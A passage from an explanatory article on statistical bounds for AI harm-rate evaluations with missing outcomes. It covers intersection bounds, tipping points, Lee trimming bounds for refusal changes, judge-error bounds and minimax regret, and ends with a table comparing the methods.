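Manski also describes intersection bounds, which combine the bounds from several incomplete datasets on the same quantity. Suppose two companies host the same open-weight model behind different output filters, and an evaluator wants to know how often the model writes harmful outputs. Through the first host, 3% of outputs are harmful and the filter blocks another 9%, so the rate is between 3% and 12%. Through the second, 8% are harmful and the filter blocks another 20%, so the rate is between 8% and 28%. If both hosts run the same model,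 its rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 8% and 12%. The lower limit comes from the second host, even though its filter blocked more than twice the share of outputs. A gap between the ranges too large to be due to chance would show that the hosts were not running the same model with the same settings.

### Tipping points

Many evaluations serve a decision with a fixed limit. The evaluator can then ask how harmful the missing outputs would have to be to change the decision. This is a tipping-point analysis. It rearranges the earlier condition for a wrong ranking, with a limit *L* in place of the competitor's harm rate:

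*b** = [*L* − (1 − *m*)*a*]/*m*.

If a company will release the system only when its harm rate is at most 8%, the tipping point is (8% − 4%)/20%, or 20% of the missing outputs. The system exceeds the limit if more than 40 of the 200 missing outputs were harmful.

The evaluator can then compare that figure with what they know. Among the 240 answers with a verdict, 16.7% were harmful. If the missing outputs were all answers, they would only have to be harmful slightly more often than the scored ones for the system to exceed 8%, so the company has little basis for approving it. With a limit of 15%, the tipping point would be 55%, and the missing outputs would have to be harmful more than three times as often as the scored answers. That is possible if a judge declines to grade the worst material, but unlikely if most of the missing outputs were truncated.

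A comparison in which both systems have missing outcomes has a line of tipping points. Suppose the second system gave 60 recorded harmful outputs and lost 100 outcomes, and write *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the two unknown rates. The first system is more harmful whenever

4% + 0.20*b*₁ > 6% + 0.10*b*₂,

or *b*₁ > 10% + *b*₂/2. If the missing outputs were equally harmful for both systems, the ranking changes at 20%. A reader who expects both rates to be around 10% can accept that the first system is safer, and one who expects 30% should conclude the opposite.

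### Two published examples

Few AI evaluations report worst-case bounds, though *JudgeSense* used them for verdicts that a judge had refused to give. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) also reports them, in a study of whether a judge's earlier verdicts affect its later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Of the 84,088 responses, 5,965 (7.1%) contained no readable verdict. The rate was 9.7% in fresh conversations and 6.3% after mostly "no" answers, and two models accounted for most of the missing verdicts.

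The average effect was −0.17 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points. Temkit describes this as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, although the paper's formula gives negative scores to shifts away from them. To bound the effect, Temkit filled in all the unreadable responses twice, first with the values that would shrink the effect most and then with those that would enlarge it most. The effect ranged from −0.025 to −0.32, so Temkit concludes that missing responses could not have reversed its sign.

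That conclusion holds for the responses collected but ignores sampling error. The published 95% interval around −0.17, which accounts for the repeated use of the same items, extends 0.04 in each direction. An interval of that width around −0.025 would include zero. The effect is probably near the middle of the range, since the extremes require every unreadable response to shift the estimate in the same direction, but a strict worst-case analysis cannot rule out zero effect. Losing only 7% of the responses created this uncertainty because the effect is small.

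*When Synthetic Users Fail*, the benchmark of how well models imitate survey respondents, reports one score that counts invalid responses as wrong and another that leaves them out. It calls these "both bounds", but the upper end of the full worst-case range would count all invalid responses as correct. The last column of the table below adds that figure for the cases with the most invalid output, all from prompts that asked for a probability for each answer.

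| Model and survey | Invalid | Counted as wrong | Left out | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, US attitudes | 57% | 22% | 51% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, values in 63 countries | 85% | 3% | 18% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, values in 63 countries | 40% | 16% | 27% | 56% |

The benchmark compares the models with a simple table of how people in each demographic group usually answer, which was right about 59% of the time on US attitudes and 40% on values. The researchers argue that counting invalid responses as wrong can only widen the models' deficit, so the models do worse either way. That is correct for someone who needs a usable answer every time. But the models might not do worse if they always produced valid output, because all three upper bounds exceed the table's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B provide better evidence on that point, because they produced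 no invalid output and still did no better than the table.

### Trimming bounds for prompts answered twice

A different kind of bound applies when safety training changes which prompts a model answers. Suppose a company splits live traffic at random, so that 1,000 harmful prompts go to the old version of a model and 1,000 similar prompts go to the new one.

| | Before safety training | After safety training |
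|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 600 | 240 |
| Harmful answers | 120 | 40 |
| Harm among answered prompts | 20% | 16.7% |

The deployed system improved, since its harm rate over all prompts fell from 12% to 4%. The company may also want to know whether the answers themselves became safer. To find out, it has to compare the versions on prompts that both would answer, but each prompt went to only one version.

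The economist David Lee published a solution in 2009 for studies of job training, where researchers observe wages only for people who have jobs. It rests on an assumption called monotonicity. Here this means that safety training made the model refuse more and never less, so the old version would have answered every prompt that the new one answers. About 240 of the old version's 600 answered prompts are then of the kind that both versions answer. Nobody knows which 240, but there are only two extremes:

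- The 240 include as many of the harmful answers as possible. All 120 fit, so the old version's rate on these prompts was at most 120/240, or 50%.
- The 240 include as few as possible. There were 480 harmless answers, more than enough to fill all 240 places, so the rate could have been 0%.

On prompts that both versions answer, the new version's harm rate is 16.7%. Safety training therefore changed the harm rate on those prompts by between −33.3 and +16.7 percentage points. The apparent improvement from 20% to 16.7% is consistent with the model's answers to those prompts having become either much safer or much more harmful.

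In general, let *h* be the old version's harm rate among answered prompts, and let *k* be the new version's number of answers divided by the old version's. The old version's rate on the shared prompts is between

max[0, 1 − (1 − *h*)/*k*] and min[1, *h*/*k*].

The range narrows as *k* approaches 1. If the new version had answered 540 prompts instead of 240, *k* would be 0.9 and the old version's rate would be between 11.1% and 22.2%. Lee's method is therefore most useful when two versions refuse at similar rates.

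Recorded categories can also narrow the bounds. Suppose 110 of the old version's 120 harmful answers were among its 200 answers about weapons, and the new version answers only 40 weapons prompts and 200 others. On the 240 shared prompts, the old version can have given at most 40 harmful answers about weapons and 10 about other topics. Its rate on those prompts was therefore at most 50/240, or 20.8%, compared with an upper bound of 50% without the categories. Safety training can have lowered the rate on the shared prompts by at most about 4 percentage points.

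Monotonicity is a strong assumption. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) lists reliance on such assumptions as a limitation of Lee's method. Developers often try to reduce refusals of harmless requests while increasing refusals of harmful ones, and later training made Tülu 3 refuse fewer encoded benign prompts. Vira Semenova has extended Lee's method to cases where the direction of change differs between recorded groups, so an evaluator could assume more refusals for harmful prompts and fewer for benign ones. Sending every prompt to both versions, if the company can do so, is simpler and avoids the problem. Even a few hundred shared prompts would show whether the new version answers requests that the old one refused.

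### When the judge makes mistakes

All the ranges so far treat each recorded verdict as correct. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive bounds for judges that mislabel outputs. Suppose a judge flags a share *w* of all outputs as harmful, catches at least a share *s* of the harmful ones and clears at least a share *t* of the harmless ones. The true harm rate is then between

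max[0, (*w* + *t* − 1)/*t*] and min[1, *w*/*s*].

The upper limit applies if the judge raised no false alarms and missed as many harmful outputs as *s* allows. The lower limit applies if it missed none and raised as many false alarms as *t* allows.

Their example uses 1,000 texts, of which experts judged 65.0% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts. It flagged 79.5% of the toxic ones and did not flag 87.1% of the others, which puts the true toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in these rates widens the range to 46.8–74.4%. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 did not narrow the range, because GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three. When the researchers recorded only how many models flagged each text, the range widened to 34.8–73.1%, so evaluators with several judges should store each judge's verdict separately.

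An evaluator who has no information on the judges' accuracy can learn nothing from their verdicts about the true rate of harmful outputs. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that this holds even if the evaluator assumes that judges flag harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones, because judges whose verdicts are unrelated to harm also satisfy that assumption.

In the running example, suppose the judge catches at least 80% of harmful answers and clears at least 95% of harmless ones. Then between 29 and 50 of the 240 scored answers were harmful, instead of 40. With the 200 missing outcomes included, the harm rate over all prompts is between 2.9% and 25%. Judge error adds about 2 points to a range that was already 20 points wide, so recovering missing outcomes would narrow the range far more than improving the judge.

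For rare harms it is the other way round. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true rate into a limit on the judged rate. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless outputs and catches a share *s* of harmful ones, a true rate of *L* corresponds to a judged rate of

*f* + (*s* − *f*)*L*.

With *f* at 5% and *s* at 80%, a true rate of 8% gives a judged rate of 11%. A true rate of 0.1% gives 5.08%, and a true rate of zero gives 5%. Telling the last two apart would require knowing the judge's false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, so an evaluator with such a judge needs people to check every flagged output.

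The accuracy limits must also hold for the outputs under test. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They did not rerun the analysis, and length may not be the cause of the drop. If judges are similarly poor at recognising harm in long agent runs, limits based on short transcripts would give much too narrow a range. Human labels can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that checking a judge against them measures agreement with the annotator, not necessarily accuracy.

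*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on judge error to improve a single estimate instead of reporting a range. The method finds the failure rate that best fits a small set of human labels and a large set of judge labels, while keeping the judge's error rates inside intervals calculated from the human labels. The limits bias the estimate if they are too tight and don't help if they are too loose. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when the researchers grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The default is 75% intervals, each of which should miss the judge's true error rate about a quarter of the time. This is reasonable for tracking a model from week to week, but it gives no worst-case guarantee.

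### Are the bounds too wide to use?

In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a conservative analysis of surveys with missing answers, but in 1977 Cochran dismissed the resulting values as too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range correctly describes what the data establish, and that researchers who find it disappointing should accept weaker conclusions rather than adopt assumptions they cannot defend.

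Manski is right that narrower estimates from the same log depend on added assumptions. But the complaint is partly fair, because the upper end of the range is often implausible. In the running example, the upper end of 24% assumes that all 200 missing outputs were harmful, and a buyer who treated that figure as realistic would reject many acceptable systems. The range calculated without added assumptions is best used as a starting point, to which the evaluator adds assumptions that readers can accept or reject.

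Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision. A range from 4% to 24% is enough to reject the system if the limit is 2% and to approve it if the limit is 30%. Many evaluations lose far fewer outcomes than the running example. For instance, GPT-OSS-120B's lowest and highest possible scores were about 2 points apart when Li and colleagues tested it on single decisions.

If the limit falls inside the range, the company can still choose without guessing *b*. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. With a limit of 8%, releasing the system could at worst put its harm rate 16 points over the limit, while withholding it could at worst reject a system that was 4 points under. If a point in either direction is equally bad, the company should withhold the system. It should release it only if a point of unnecessary caution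 is more than four times as bad as a point of excess harm. The company must still decide how to weigh the two mistakes, as it would even with complete data. It could also postpone the decision and recover some of the 200 outcomes, which may be a smaller loss than either mistake.

### The methods compared

Each method below estimates the harm rate of the deployed system in the running example, with refusals counted as harmless. Lee's bounds do not appear because they compare two systems.

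| Method | Assumption | Harm rate over all 1,000 prompts | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count missing outcomes as harmless | None of the 200 was harmful | 4% | Blanks that users would also receive |
| Drop missing outcomes | The 200 were as harmful as the other 800 | 5% | Server errors unrelated to the prompt |
| Weight by category, or multiple imputation | Within each category, missing and recorded outcomes were equally harmful | 5.9% | Losses that depend on recorded features, such as timeouts on long prompts |
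| Weight answers and refusals separately | All 200 were answers, as harmful as the scored ones | 7.3% | Truncated answers |
| Selection model | The odds of loss were three times as high for harmful outputs | 6.7% | Losses that probably depend on harm, such as a judge's refusals |
| Second measurement by a classifier | The classifier is equally accurate on scored and unscored outputs | Depends on what it flags | Outputs without a verdict |
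| Follow up a random 50 | The recovered outcomes are correct | 10%, if 15 of the 50 are harmful | Any failure the evaluator can rerun or regrade |
| Worst-case bounds | None | 4% to 24% | Any failure, including text that nobody can recover |
| Bounds with stated limits | Between 5% and 50% of the 200 were harmful | 5% to 14% | Failures whose cause is partly known |
| Bounds with judge error | The judge catches at least 80% of harmful answers and clears at least 95% of harmless ones | 2.9% to 25% | Missing outcomes combined with an imperfect judge |
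| Tipping point for an 8% limit | None | Above 8% if more than 40 of the 200 were harmful | Any failure, when a decision has a fixed limit |
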